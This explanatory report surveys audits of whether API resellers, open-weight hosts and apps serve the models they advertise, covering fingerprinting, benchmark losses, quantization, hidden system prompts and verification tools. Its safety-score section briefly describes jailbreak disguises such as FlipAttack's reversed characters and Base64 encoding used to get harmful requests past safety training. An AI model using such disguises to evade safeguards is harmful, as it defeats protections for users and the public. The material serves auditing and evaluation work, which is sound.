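Zhang and colleagues found resellers in the published code of academic papers. They began with papers accepted in 2024 at the ICLR and ACL conferences and kept the 2,113 that had public code. Of these projects, 92 called a language model through an API, and 21 of those used a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for the shadow APIs' web addresses, collected new addresses from the code they found, and repeated the search until they found no new ones.

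The researchers counted a service only if it met their definition of a shadow API and the code replaced an official address with the service's own but kept an official model name. This left 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Four of the services have since closed.

They then audited three of the services, A, E and H, which were popular and open to the public and sold all the models the researchers wanted to test. Each sold eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 endpoints. The tests ran from September to December 2025, so the models are now old. Zhang and colleagues do not extend the results to the other 14 services.

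The three sellers are quite different. An individual runs A, and a company with a registered website runs H. E also belongs to an individual and buys from more than 54 suppliers. It labels some of its endpoints as reverse-engineered, distilled or degraded, so customers who chose those had at least some warning. Zhang and colleagues tested only the endpoints that E labelled as official.

### What the fingerprints matched

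Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap to identify the models. It compares an endpoint's answers with stored fingerprints and picks the nearest one. Their library covered 60 models, including all eight they were testing. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the nearest fingerprint belonged to a different model from the one advertised. Another three endpoints matched the advertised model, but their distance from its fingerprint was more than 1.25 times the official endpoint's distance.

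The table lists the 11 mismatches. A smaller distance means a closer match. The last column gives the distance between the official endpoint and the stored fingerprint of the same model.

| Model sold | Reseller | Nearest fingerprint | Distance | Official endpoint's distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B | 17.43 | 20.01 |
| GPT-5 | A | GLM-4-9B | 20.88 | 13.14 |
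| GPT-5 | E | GLM-4-9B | 23.50 | 13.14 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B | 23.40 | 11.83 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A | DeepSeek-Chat | 19.02 | 17.04 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | H | DeepSeek-Chat | 22.68 | 17.04 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 19.77 | 11.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o | 16.66 | 20.01 |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 | 18.04 | 14.57 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | A | Gemini-2.5-flash | 17.02 | 17.54 |
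| Gemini-2.0-flash | E | Gemini-2.5-flash | 14.10 | 17.54 |

The top six rows match a weaker or cheaper model, and the seventh matches an older version. The bottom four match a newer or more expensive model than the one on sale, which wouldn't save the seller money. GPT-5 cost five times as much as GPT-5-mini at OpenAI's prices, but H charged only 9% more than the official price for GPT-5-mini. If H served GPT-5, it lost money on every request unless it got the tokens well below list price. A reseller relying on free credit might send requests to whichever account still has some. LLMmap may also have misidentified a closely related model.

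The two GPT-5 endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model that costs very little to run, scored only 2.22 to 7.78 percentage points below the official endpoint on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Over three runs, that is two to seven more wrong answers out of 90. Zhang and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, on the same problems, and it scored 3.33%, or one problem in 30, so GLM-4-9B could hardly have scored so close to GPT-5.

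The reply lengths also seem inconsistent with GLM-4-9B. GPT-5 reasons before it answers, for longer on some questions than on others, so its token counts vary a lot. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the standard deviation was 1,598 tokens at the official endpoint, 1,457 at A and 1,396 at E. For the three models in the audit that do not reason before answering, the standard deviations at the official endpoints were between 66 and 384 tokens.

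The simplest explanation is that LLMmap matched both endpoints to the nearest model in its library and the nearest model was wrong, because both lay further from the GLM-4-9B fingerprint than any official endpoint lay from its own. It is less likely that the resellers mixed GPT-5 and the small model at random. If GPT-5 solves 90% of the AIME problems and the small model 3%, a loss of 7.78 points would mean that the small model answered about 9% of the problems, and at that rate nearly all the fingerprint questions would have gone to GPT-5 too. However, the published data cannot rule out that a reseller sent short, easy-looking questions to the small model and hard mathematics to GPT-5.

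The Gemma match has the same problem. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam, H's version of DeepSeek-Chat scored only 1.3 points below the official one. The two were both right or both wrong on 94% of the questions. A model with 9 billion weights is unlikely to agree so often with a far larger one.

DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat seem to be two modes of one model, since A sells them as "deepseek-v3.2-thinking" and "deepseek-v3.2". If so, the two mismatches between them would reflect less reasoning rather than different weights. A's endpoint lost 38.89 points on AIME, which could happen if reasoning were turned off. But neither A's endpoint nor H's behaved like a model that had stopped reasoning altogether. H's token counts varied about as much as the official Reasoner's and A's varied three times as much, while the official Chat's varied only a tenth as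 much as the Reasoner's.

The remaining case is the GPT-4o-mini that H sold. Its answers matched Qwen2.5-7B's fingerprint more closely than the official endpoint's answers matched GPT-4o-mini's. Model Equality Testing flagged H's endpoint on both AIME and GPQA, and its AIME score fell sharply. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 42.93% on GPQA, against 44.61% for the official GPT-4o-mini, but only 3.33% on AIME, against 14.44%. A customer who compared only GPQA scores would have noticed nothing wrong. Even in this case the fingerprint match is probabilistic, but the other evidence supports it.

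### How reliable were the tests?

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on six endpoints whose models they knew. Three served the advertised model, and three reproduced substitutions found in the audit: GPT-5 replaced by GLM-4-9B, Gemini-2.0-flash by Gemini-2.5-flash, and DeepSeek-Reasoner by DeepSeek-Chat.

| Method | Correct decisions | False alarms | Missed swaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
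| LLMmap | 96.00% | 3.00% | 5.00% |
| Model Equality Testing | 88.33% | 4.67% | 18.67% |

These figures show that LLMmap can recognise GLM-4-9B when it is answering, but not how often LLMmap names GLM-4-9B wrongly, for example because of a hidden system prompt or because the model answering is missing from the library. All three substitutes were in the library. If a reseller had replaced GPT-5 with GPT-4.1, which was not in the library, LLMmap could not have named it.

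With a false-alarm rate of 3%, fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints would fail on average. In the comparison described earlier, Fang and colleagues found that LLMmap wrongly flagged five of 16 genuine endpoints, and at that rate seven or eight of 24 would fail. The lower rate may be more accurate for plain endpoints, because Fang and colleagues had adapted the method and Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on the exact models they were checking, but resellers' endpoints are often not plain.

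Zhang and colleagues also ran Model Equality Testing on the resellers, using AIME, GPQA and two sets of harmful requests. The test flagged 40 of 66 comparisons: 19 of 22 at A, 14 at H and seven at E. This is good evidence that the replies differed from the official ones, but the test also flags honest changes to settings.

Passing the test did not guarantee that an endpoint served the official model either. A's version of Gemini-2.5-pro scored 40 points below the official endpoint on AIME, yet the test found no difference on the same problems, and its fingerprint was exactly as close as the official endpoint's (18.04). The test did flag A's endpoint on GPQA, so the result depended on which questions the auditors used.

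### The Gemini collapse

The largest loss of accuracy was for Gemini-2.5-flash, which scored 83.82% on MedQA through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. On a set of legal reasoning questions from LegalBench, it lost between 40.10 and 42.73 points. Fingerprinting with LLMmap still identified it as Gemini-2.5-flash every time.

Across the medical and legal tests, the paper's headline average loss for the three models was 16.96 points at A, 15.71 at E and 14.75 at H. Gemini-2.5-flash accounts for at least 87% of that loss at each reseller, based on the counts of right and wrong answers. The GPT-5-mini endpoints stayed within about 1.3 points of the official scores. DeepSeek-Chat came nearly as close at E and H, but at A it lost 9.98 points on the legal questions.

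Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers served the real Gemini but cut its reasoning budget to save money. This would explain the correct fingerprint, but it fits the other results poorly. DeepSeek-Chat, which does no separate reasoning, scored about 73% on the same medical questions, so a lack of reasoning should not have lowered Gemini's score to 37%. On GPQA, the resellers' Gemini replies varied in length at least as much as the official ones, which suggests the model was still reasoning at length on that test.

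The three scores were also almost identical, at 36.9%, 37.3% and 36.6% in the first run. Independent sellers would be unlikely to damage a model to the same degree. They may have bought from the same supplier, or their software may have mishandled Gemini's replies in the same way, perhaps by cutting them off before the final answer. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. The cause would hardly matter to a customer with a medical question, but the collapse is weak evidence of model substitution.

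On the mathematics and science tests, the average losses were smaller, at 9.81 points for A, 6.46 for H and 2.64 for E. Models that reason before answering accounted for most of the losses. E's scores were close to those of the official endpoints on most models, and its GPT-5-mini scored 1.18 points higher on GPQA, presumably by chance.

### Safety scores

Zhang and colleagues also tested how the endpoints responded to harmful requests, using 100 requests from JailbreakBench and 50 from AdvBench. They disguised the requests in four ways known to get past models' safety training. In one, called FlipAttack, they reversed the characters of a request and asked the model to restore the original order. GPT-4o-mini then scored each answer, giving higher scores to more harmful answers.

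Under FlipAttack, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 on JailbreakBench, while the resellers' versions scored 0.67 to 0.68. On AdvBench, the official model scored 0.95 and the resellers' versions scored about 0.82. A researcher who tested Gemini through one of these resellers would have concluded that it was safer than it was.

The resellers' versions were sometimes more harmful than the official model, but by much less. When requests were encoded in Base64, which writes data as plain letters and digits, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 at reseller A on JailbreakBench, compared with 0.02 for the official model, and 0.05 compared with 0.01 on AdvBench. The paper describes these as twofold and fivefold increases. On 50 requests, though, a difference of 0.04 is two more fully harmful answers, and a few borderline judgements by GPT-4o-mini could produce it.

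### Prices and costs

Pricing varied among the mismatched endpoints. Reseller A charged the official GPT-5 price for an endpoint that matched GLM-4-9B. Reseller H charged 1.09 times the official GPT-4o-mini price for one that matched Qwen2.5-7B. Reseller A also charged more than seven times the official Gemini-2.0-flash price for an endpoint that matched Gemini-2.5-flash. That was more than Google charged for either model, so the customer was overcharged whichever one answered, but would not have received a worse model than advertised.

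Zhang and colleagues conclude that an endpoint's price does not predict how much accuracy it loses. They fitted a regression that predicted each endpoint's loss of accuracy from its price relative to the official one, its fingerprint distance, whether the fingerprint matched, and whether the model was a reasoning model. The coefficient for price was −1.45, with a standard error of 2.06. They say this "directly refutes" the idea that more expensive resellers are more faithful.

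That is too strong for 24 data points from three sellers. The 95% confidence interval for the price coefficient runs from about −5.8 to +2.9, so doubling the price from the official level might cut the loss of accuracy by nearly six points or add nearly three. Only three of the 24 endpoints cost more than 1.1 times the official price, so the estimate depends heavily on them. The results also depend on which endpoints are included. A mismatched fingerprint predicted an extra loss of 0.22 points with all 24 endpoints, but 7.72 points without the three Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints.

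In an earlier, exploratory measurement, Zhang and colleagues counted the GPT-5 tokens that each service returned on GPQA and priced them at OpenAI's rates. The official endpoint returned $14.84 worth of tokens, A $5.70, E $5.35 and H $7.77. Their main conclusions don't rely on these figures. H's GPT-5 passed the fingerprint test but still returned only about half as many tokens as the official endpoint. A lower reasoning budget could cause this, and might also alter the fingerprints at A and E without lowering their AIME scores much.

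The paper presents its estimate of the cost to research as a scenario. If the experiments in 30% of the 187 papers (about 56) had to be repeated, and each paper needed $50 to $500 of API calls and 40 hours of work at $50 an hour, the total would be $115,000 to $140,000, most of it for researchers' time. The 30% is an assumption, and nobody has established how many of the papers used a substituted model.

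### Newer audits

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten unnamed commercial gateways. They trained a classifier for each model on replies from the official endpoints, using features such as correctness, number of reasoning steps, length and formatting. They sent 55 questions to each gateway five times and counted how many of the 275 replies looked like the advertised model's.

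The classifier recognised 97% of replies from the official GPT-5 endpoint as GPT-5. Of the nine gateways that sold the model, five had rates between 89% and 97%, and the other four had 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%. If substitution was the only cause of the lower rates and the classifier never mistook a substitute's reply for GPT-5, the gateway at 13% sent about 87% of its GPT-5 requests to another model.

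A hidden system prompt or a limit on reply length would also lower these rates, because the classifier relies on length and format. Lin and colleagues tested the classifier on official endpoints and on five models it wasn't trained on, and it didn't misidentify any of the five as a known model. They didn't test it on gateways that serve the advertised model with unusual settings. Such settings alone might explain a rate of 71%, but a rate of 13% is hard to attribute to them.

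In a newer and more careful audit, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in October 2026. Ten charged less than the official price, and ten charged the official price or more. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that the official endpoint usually answered correctly and that at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times and compared each reseller's accuracy with the official endpoint's.

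The test flagged seven of the ten cheap resellers for at least one model, and two of the ten others. If price made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. This suggests that cheap resellers are riskier, but the result does not meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A stricter count flagged seven cheap resellers and one other, which lowered the probability to 2%, but Wu and colleagues added that count after seeing the first result and say it should not be treated as stronger evidence.

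Some of the gaps were very large. One cheap reseller's Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, against 100% for the official endpoint, and another's answered 42%, against 99%. At the other extreme, one reseller was flagged for a 5.6-point loss on Astra that disappeared when Wu and colleagues repeated the test.

The researchers repeated the test on 35 of the 36 combinations of reseller and model, 11 to 18 days after the first round. Nine combinations were flagged in both rounds, five only in the first, two only in the second, and 19 in neither. One of the two flagged only in the second round was Astra from a full-price reseller, which had matched the official endpoint in the first. In the second round, it sometimes said that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature and the 2026 Super Bowl had not yet taken place, and other times answered the same questions correctly. These mixed answers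 are consistent with some requests going to an older model, and they are among the most direct signs of partial substitution in any of these audits.

A hidden prompt, rather than a substituted model, could plausibly explain most of the other flags. Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to the resellers and the official endpoints and compared the number of input tokens reported. For one request, OpenAI reported 36 tokens and three resellers reported about 4,417. Five resellers reported over 4,000 more tokens than the official endpoints did, and one of them reported almost 60,000 more. All five were flagged for accuracy in both rounds.

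A long hidden prompt can make a genuine model perform much worse. In an early pilot, Wu and colleagues told the official Opus 5 to decline questions it could not answer, and it answered 6 of 40 correctly. When they removed the instruction, it answered 20 correctly. Hidden prompts also fit Lenhard's account of how resellers get access to models. If a reseller passes requests through another company's chatbot or coding tool, the customer gets the genuine model, but the model also receives that product's instructions. However, false token counts could produce the same surplus in reported tokens without any hidden text.

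The 11 resellers that were not flagged in the first round may still have swapped some answers. Wu and colleagues simulated partial swaps by mixing real answers from different models. When they replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family, only 4% of simulations were flagged, compared with 78% when they replaced half. The sample also leaves out much of the market, because Wu and colleagues included only resellers with an English interface, payment by card or PayPal, and a minimum deposit of $15 or less, whereas most of the trade that Lenhard describes is Chinese.

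### Accusations against resellers of Claude

Public accusations go beyond what the audits found. The documentation for Claude Verifier, a free desktop program, alleges that resellers sometimes swap the model behind a Claude name. It lists Qwen and DeepSeek among the model families the program tries to distinguish from Claude, but gives no cases of substitution. SOCRadar's *Dark Token Economy*, an article by a security company about unauthorised sellers of Claude, GPT and Gemini, puts the rate of substitution at "nearly half of calls".

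That figure is close to the 45.83% reported by Zhang and colleagues, and may be a misreading of it. Their figure is the share of 24 endpoints, at three resellers, whose fingerprints matched another model. It does not measure the share of calls, and none of the 24 endpoints sold Claude.

The audits that included Claude found differences but did not identify a substitute. Six of the gateways tested by Lin and colleagues sold Claude Sonnet 4.0, and the classifier recognised between 58% and 97% of their replies, compared with 97% of official replies. Wu and colleagues flagged Opus 5 at eight of 20 resellers in their first round. Neither audit shows that these resellers served a cheap Chinese model, though some may well have. Both sets of results are also consistent with the resellers serving genuine Claude with a hidden prompt.

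### Checking sites and tools

Several services now let customers test a reseller. Zhang and colleagues mention two, hvoy.ai and cctest.ai, that run automatic checks on an endpoint. They also found resellers displaying "model verification passed" badges on their price pages. The reliability of such a badge depends on the test behind it, and the seller chooses which test to display.

Wu and colleagues found that the public descriptions of two monitoring sites, Hvoy AI and LLMTest, omit the validation data and false-alarm rates a customer would need to interpret a score. They also cite a brief by BazaarLink Research that reports only 625 probes across 171 endpoints over 14 days, an average of fewer than four per endpoint.

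Claude Verifier's method is published in more detail, which makes its weaknesses easier to see. The program sends 47 fixed prompts to an endpoint. Six ask about the model's identity, 15 concern politically sensitive subjects in China, such as Tiananmen and Taiwan, and the rest are meant to trick the model or test its abilities. The program checks each reply for expected words and warning words. It can also compare the reply with five stored samples from the real Claude by counting pairs of adjacent characters, and it reports a score of at least 0.6 as close to genuine.

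The documentation gives no error rates for these checks. The evidence on self-identification showed that genuine models sometimes give the wrong name and that substitutes sometimes give the right one. Questions about Chinese politics might expose a Chinese model, but they would not detect a swap from an expensive Claude model to a cheaper one. Comparing character pairs measures wording more than meaning, so a genuine model that phrased its answer differently could score badly.

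The program disguises its requests as traffic from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and its developer claims in the documentation that an endpoint therefore cannot treat them differently. But the 47 prompts are public, so a reseller could still recognise them by their text. The developer seems aware that some endpoints wrongly pass the program's checks, and asks users to report them.

Auditors also disagree about which response times are suspicious. Claude Verifier and Zhang and colleagues both use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the response times divided by their average. Claude Verifier flags values below 0.18 as suspiciously uniform, while Zhang and colleagues advise auditors to flag values above 0.15. The two calculate it over different sets of requests, but an endpoint that passes one rule could easily fail the other. When Lin and colleagues sent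 repeated questions to OpenAI's own endpoint for GPT-4o, the values ranged from 0.35 to 0.67.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test an endpoint by asking it to make simple choices, such as picking a letter, a number or a colour. They repeat five such questions for a total of 250 requests, then compare how often each answer appears with how often it appeared in earlier responses from the official endpoint. Once those earlier responses have been recorded, an audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048. It also gives an approximate probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that changed settings can cause false alarms and that resellers may recognise the questions.

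## Do hosts of open-weight models serve the model as released?

Most hosts seem to run the developer's released weights or a compressed copy of them, and there is little public evidence that established hosts swap in a different model. The same model can still score much worse at one host than at another. The large gaps that people have traced usually came from a software fault or a restrictive setting. Secret quantization is harder to rule out, because hosts don't always state their precision and a small loss of quality is hard to measure.

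### What a host saves by quantizing

A host needs at least ten 80-gigabyte GPUs to hold the 800 gigabytes of weights in the 16-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, but only three to hold the 4-bit version. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, the minimum rent falls from $480 a day to $144. Real services need more GPUs than this because customers' requests also take up memory.

Quantization can also make a model faster. The weights of Llama-3.1-70B take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, so the host has to split them across two GPUs, which must constantly exchange data. At 4 bits, the weights take up 35 gigabytes and fit on one GPU. According to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), removing that exchange can speed up the service more than the quantization itself does.

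### What the customer loses

8-bit versions of a model usually lose little accuracy. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* summarises work by Kurtic and colleagues, who ran over 500,000 evaluations on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. The 8-bit floating-point (FP8) versions showed no measurable loss, and the 8-bit integer (INT8) versions lost 1% to 3%. In *Towards Green AI* (2026), INT8 models stayed within 2.5% of the original's accuracy in most cases.

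An average can hide a larger loss on one kind of question. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), none of the five models lost more than 1.9% on multiple-choice medical questions at 8 bits. But Qwen2.5-7B's 8-bit score on emergency scenarios fell from 0.289 to 0.262, a relative loss of 9.4%. This was the worst 8-bit result in the study, so some of the drop may be chance.

At 4 bits, the loss depends heavily on the method. *Towards Green AI* reports substantial drops on most tasks for five 4-bit methods, while a sixth, AutoAWQ, often stayed within 2.5% or 5% of the original. One of the five, NF4, did much better in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), where no model lost more than 3.1 percentage points on any of four tests. That paper mainly argues that accuracy scores can stay nearly the same while the ways a model fails change.

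In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026), 4-bit versions of models usually kept their accuracy on general tests but lost more on reasoning tests. The small Qwen3-4B dropped sharply on AIME 2025, while most of the losses for Qwen3-30B were under four points. The paper also reports that low-bit models produce longer reasoning, so a customer who pays by the token could pay more for a worse answer.

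A host can also round the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. In *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B kept 87% to 97% of its 16-bit accuracy, depending on the method, when both weights and activations were rounded to 4 bits.

Many of these tests used models with 14 billion weights or fewer. Larger models tolerate rounding better, so customers of the biggest open-weight models probably lose less than the worst of these figures.

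A 4-bit label doesn't necessarily mean that the host compressed the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K3 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few blocks of weights, the "experts", for each token. Both models' experts already had 4-bit weights at release, according to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* and vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). A host has much less to gain from quantizing a model that the developer has already compressed.

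### One model at fifteen hosts

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and within days the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had compared the model's performance across hosts. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports the scores on AIME 2025, which each host's version attempted 32 times. The median score was 93.3% (28 of 30 problems) at six hosts, 83.3% at Amazon, 80% at Microsoft Azure, and 36.7% (11 problems) at CompactifAI.

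CompactifAI's low score is the easiest to explain because the company advertises highly compressed versions of open models. It also says these versions keep the original accuracy, which this result contradicts.

Azure's score had a different cause. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. That version ignored the requested reasoning effort, so customers who asked for high effort got medium, apparently without Azure intending it. Azure fixed the fault, and by 20 August its median had risen to 93.3%.

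The blogger Durner quotes Romain Huet of OpenAI, who also blamed differences in implementation. In *Provider Variance*, Clark (2025) gave OpenRouter's view that hosts need some weeks to get a new model running well, and noted that the gaps had narrowed by September.

Some gaps remained, or had returned, more than a year later. In *Token Arena* (2026), 19 endpoints for the model differed by up to 9.5 points on AIME 2025. Artificial Analysis now runs the released weights on its own machines, at the highest precision recommended for the model, and reports each host's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy in that run. The score gives equal weight to three tests, which cover hard academic questions, recall from long documents, and tool calling, in which the model writes a structured request, such as a flight search, for other software to carry out. The table gives the November 2026 results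 from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

| Host | Accuracy, % of reference | Cost per benchmark task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Bedrock | 104 | $0.35 |
| Nebius | 102 | $0.35 |
| Baseten | 100 | $0.24 |
| CoreWeave | 100 | $0.07 |
| Crusoe | 100 | $0.12 |
| SambaNova | 99 | $0.49 |
| DeepInfra | 98 | $0.09 |
| Scaleway | 98 | $0.39 |
| Microsoft Azure | 97 | $0.35 |
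| Parasail | 97 | $0.17 |
| Novita | 93 | $0.12 |
| Cerebras | 92 | $0.76 |
| Groq | 90 | $0.32 |
| Together AI | 81 | $0.35 |
| Google Vertex | 78 | $0.21 |

Differences of a few points above or below 100 may be noise, but scores of 78 and 81 are probably too low to be explained that way. Together AI was among the best hosts on AIME in August 2025, and Amazon was among the worst. The tests are different, but a customer who chose a host based on the 2025 results would have had little reason to expect these scores.

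Cost is a poor guide too. The two cheapest hosts scored 100% and 98%, and the most expensive scored 92%. Cost per task depends on reply length as well as price, so a host that cuts replies short makes each task cheaper.

Quantization is unlikely to explain most of the spread for gpt-oss-120b, because the model's expert layers already have 4-bit weights, although a host could still compress other parts. When it launched the index in August, Artificial Analysis (2026) pointed to other causes. Some endpoints scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference, and hosts differed in how they parsed and formatted the calls. Some endpoints produced far fewer reasoning tokens at the same setting, and some cut off the long documents because their context windows (the limit on how much text a model can take in) were too short.

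The results for other models were similar. For GLM-5.2, the main problem was a cap on reply length, which stopped the model before it had finished reasoning. Endpoints with the tightest caps scored half the reference score or less on the hard academic questions. Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

A host can match the reference model's accuracy without producing the same text. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared pairs of hosts serving the same model using IRIS, their random-string test, which flagged 14 of 15 pairs as different. They attribute the differences to quantization and low-level GPU code. This makes the 2024 finding that 11 of 31 Llama endpoints departed from the released weights less alarming than it sounds.

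### Moonshot's vendor verifier

Moonshot AI built a test for hosts of its models. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), the company says that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts and that customers had no easy way to check. The test sends a host a fixed set of prompts and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's API, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. It checks whether the model calls tools for the same prompts and whether the calls are valid.

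Durner, in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, cites results in which the similarity of one host's Kimi K2 to the official version was 38.45 percentage points lower. Such a large gap is weaker evidence of a swap than it appears, because an engineer who tested the genuine weights got an even worse failure.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened. On about 4,000 test requests, Moonshot's API made 1,286 tool calls, all of them valid. The engineer downloaded the official Kimi K2 weights, ran them on vLLM, and got 218 valid calls.

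Three faults were responsible:

- A chat template turns a conversation into the exact text format that a model learned in training. vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often carried on with plain text when it should have started a reply.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template pasted the list's code into the prompt.
- The parser, which reads tool calls out of the model's text, rejected any call whose label was slightly wrong. It expected the form "functions.search:2" and discarded "search:2".

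After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. More than 300 were still invalid, including some to tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's API prevents such calls with extra software, the "Enforcer", which restricts the model to the tools offered. The API also corrects the labels of earlier tool calls before passing them to the model. vLLM did neither, so a host could run exactly the released weights and still perform worse than the official API.

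Moonshot AI released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside Kimi K2.6 in 2026. The company says in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that wrong decoding settings caused a significant portion of the strange benchmark scores users reported. Its own API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 when the model is reasoning.

Moonshot's new verifier first checks that the host enforces the right settings, then tests image reading, visual questions, AIME 2025 maths problems, tool calls and coding. Moonshot included AIME because long answers expose memory bugs and quantization losses that short tests miss. The full evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so few ordinary customers will run it. Moonshot has promised a public leaderboard. It competes with these hosts for customers, which gives it a reason to publicise their failures. However, it has published every test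 except the coding one, so anyone can rerun those.

### How OpenRouter chooses a host

OpenRouter used to strongly favour cheaper hosts. *How OpenRouter Model Routing Works* describes a default that weighted hosts by the inverse square of their price, so a host charging $1 per million tokens was nine times as likely to get a request as one charging $3. Under the newer rules in *Provider Routing*, OpenRouter also weighs speed, reliability, and whether the host's tool calls are well formed, but precision is not a listed factor.

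OpenRouter labels endpoints by precision, from 4-bit to 32-bit or "unknown", and customers can restrict their requests to the levels they accept. *Forty Questions* (2026), which audited 104 OpenRouter endpoints for 14 open models, treats these labels as declarations by the hosts and notes that prices for a single model differed by up to thirtyfold. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where people compare models, warns that some hosts, notably on OpenRouter, may serve 8-bit or lower versions without explicitly saying so. The site's team tries to avoid heavily quantized versions but can't always see what a host has done.

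A customer who wants one particular host on OpenRouter has to name it and turn off fallbacks. Otherwise, OpenRouter may use another host when the first one fails. The name "deepinfra" covers all of DeepInfra's endpoints for a model, so a customer who wants the one labelled as 8-bit has to write "deepinfra/fp8". A host may also ignore settings it doesn't support unless the customer requires support for every setting in the request.

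*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) pinned its hosts carefully. It ran DeepSeek and Qwen through two named hosts each, with fallbacks off, and confirmed that the host recorded for each of the 200 runs was the chosen one. This rules out an accidental mixture of hosts, but not the possibility that a host was dishonest about the model it served.

### Accusations and replies

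In April 2026, users of the discussion site Hacker News debated Moonshot's new verifier. The operator of Glama, a gateway that competes with OpenRouter, wrote that it had dropped all third-party hosts because some were "obviously lying about their quantization". Another user, in the *Kimi vendor verifier* thread, said that 20% to 30% of Kimi's attempted tool calls on Amazon Bedrock silently ended the conversation. Both claims are unverified. The Bedrock problem, as described, is a serving fault much like those in vLLM.

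OpenRouter has defended its hosts. Clark wrote in 2025 that the company didn't believe any of them had ever deliberately lowered a model's quality, and noted that DeepInfra's 4-bit version of DeepSeek 3.1 was competitive with the others. Oliva (2026), in *Auto Exacto*, went further and said OpenRouter had seen no measurable effect on tool calls from quantization alone. Oliva mostly blamed faulty parsers, and cited a test of science questions in which Novita's 4-bit endpoint beat 8-bit ones.

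OpenRouter's data support the claim that some hosts handle tool calls much worse than others. When it began sending requests with tools to the better hosts first, GLM-5's tool-call failure rate dropped from roughly 8% to 1%. But OpenRouter's business depends on these hosts, and tool calls are only one kind of task. OpenRouter also acknowledges in its routing guide that some hosts serve more heavily quantized versions that perform worse than the same model elsewhere.

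### When does quantization count as substitution?

A host can argue that a quantized model is still the same model. The weights come from the same training, the loss in quality at 8 bits is often too small to notice, and the savings allow lower prices. A customer can answer that they are paying for the model's behaviour, and that a 4-bit copy that fails more hard problems is a worse product under the same name.

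Researchers use different standards for whether a host serves the model as released. *API-TAIL* counts endpoints with 8-bit, 16-bit or unstated precision as ordinary honest endpoints and puts 4-bit endpoints in a separate group. Artificial Analysis avoids the question by measuring how much accuracy the hosted model keeps, whatever the host did to the weights. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) treats a hosted model as a service defined by factors including the weights, host, context limit, price and date of measurement.

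A host that serves a model at 4 bits has substituted it if the host advertises 8 bits, even if nobody can measure the loss in quality, but not if it advertises 4. Substitution is harder to judge when the host states no precision. A reasonable default would be the precision the developer recommends. An unlabelled 4-bit copy would then be fine for gpt-oss-120b but not for GLM-5.2, whose reference version uses 8 bits.

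Faulty templates and parsers don't count as substitution, because the host is running the right weights and gains nothing from the fault. A cap on reply length or context is more suspect because it can save the host money, but a customer can find it by reading the documentation or sending a long request.

The pattern of failures offers some clues to the cause. If tool calls fail but mathematics scores are normal, the most likely cause is the parser or template. Replies that stop mid-sentence suggest a cap on output, and failures only on long documents suggest a short context window. A modest loss mainly on hard reasoning problems could come from quantization or a reduced reasoning budget, so the customer should compare the number of reasoning tokens with a reference before accusing the host of either.

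## When do apps and model developers switch models without saying so?

In the cases companies have confirmed, they switched models silently mainly because a safety filter had flagged the request. OpenAI did this in ChatGPT in 2025 and in its coding tool, Codex, in 2026. None of the companies below admitted to swapping a model to save money, but this is limited evidence that they didn't, because a company has much more reason to confirm a safety measure than a cost cut.

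| What the customer selected | What answered | Reason the company gave | Was it substitution? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, September 2025 | GPT-5 or a reasoning model, for sensitive messages | Safety | Yes, with partial disclosure |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GPT-5.2, for requests flagged as a cyber risk | Safety | Yes, until OpenAI added notices |
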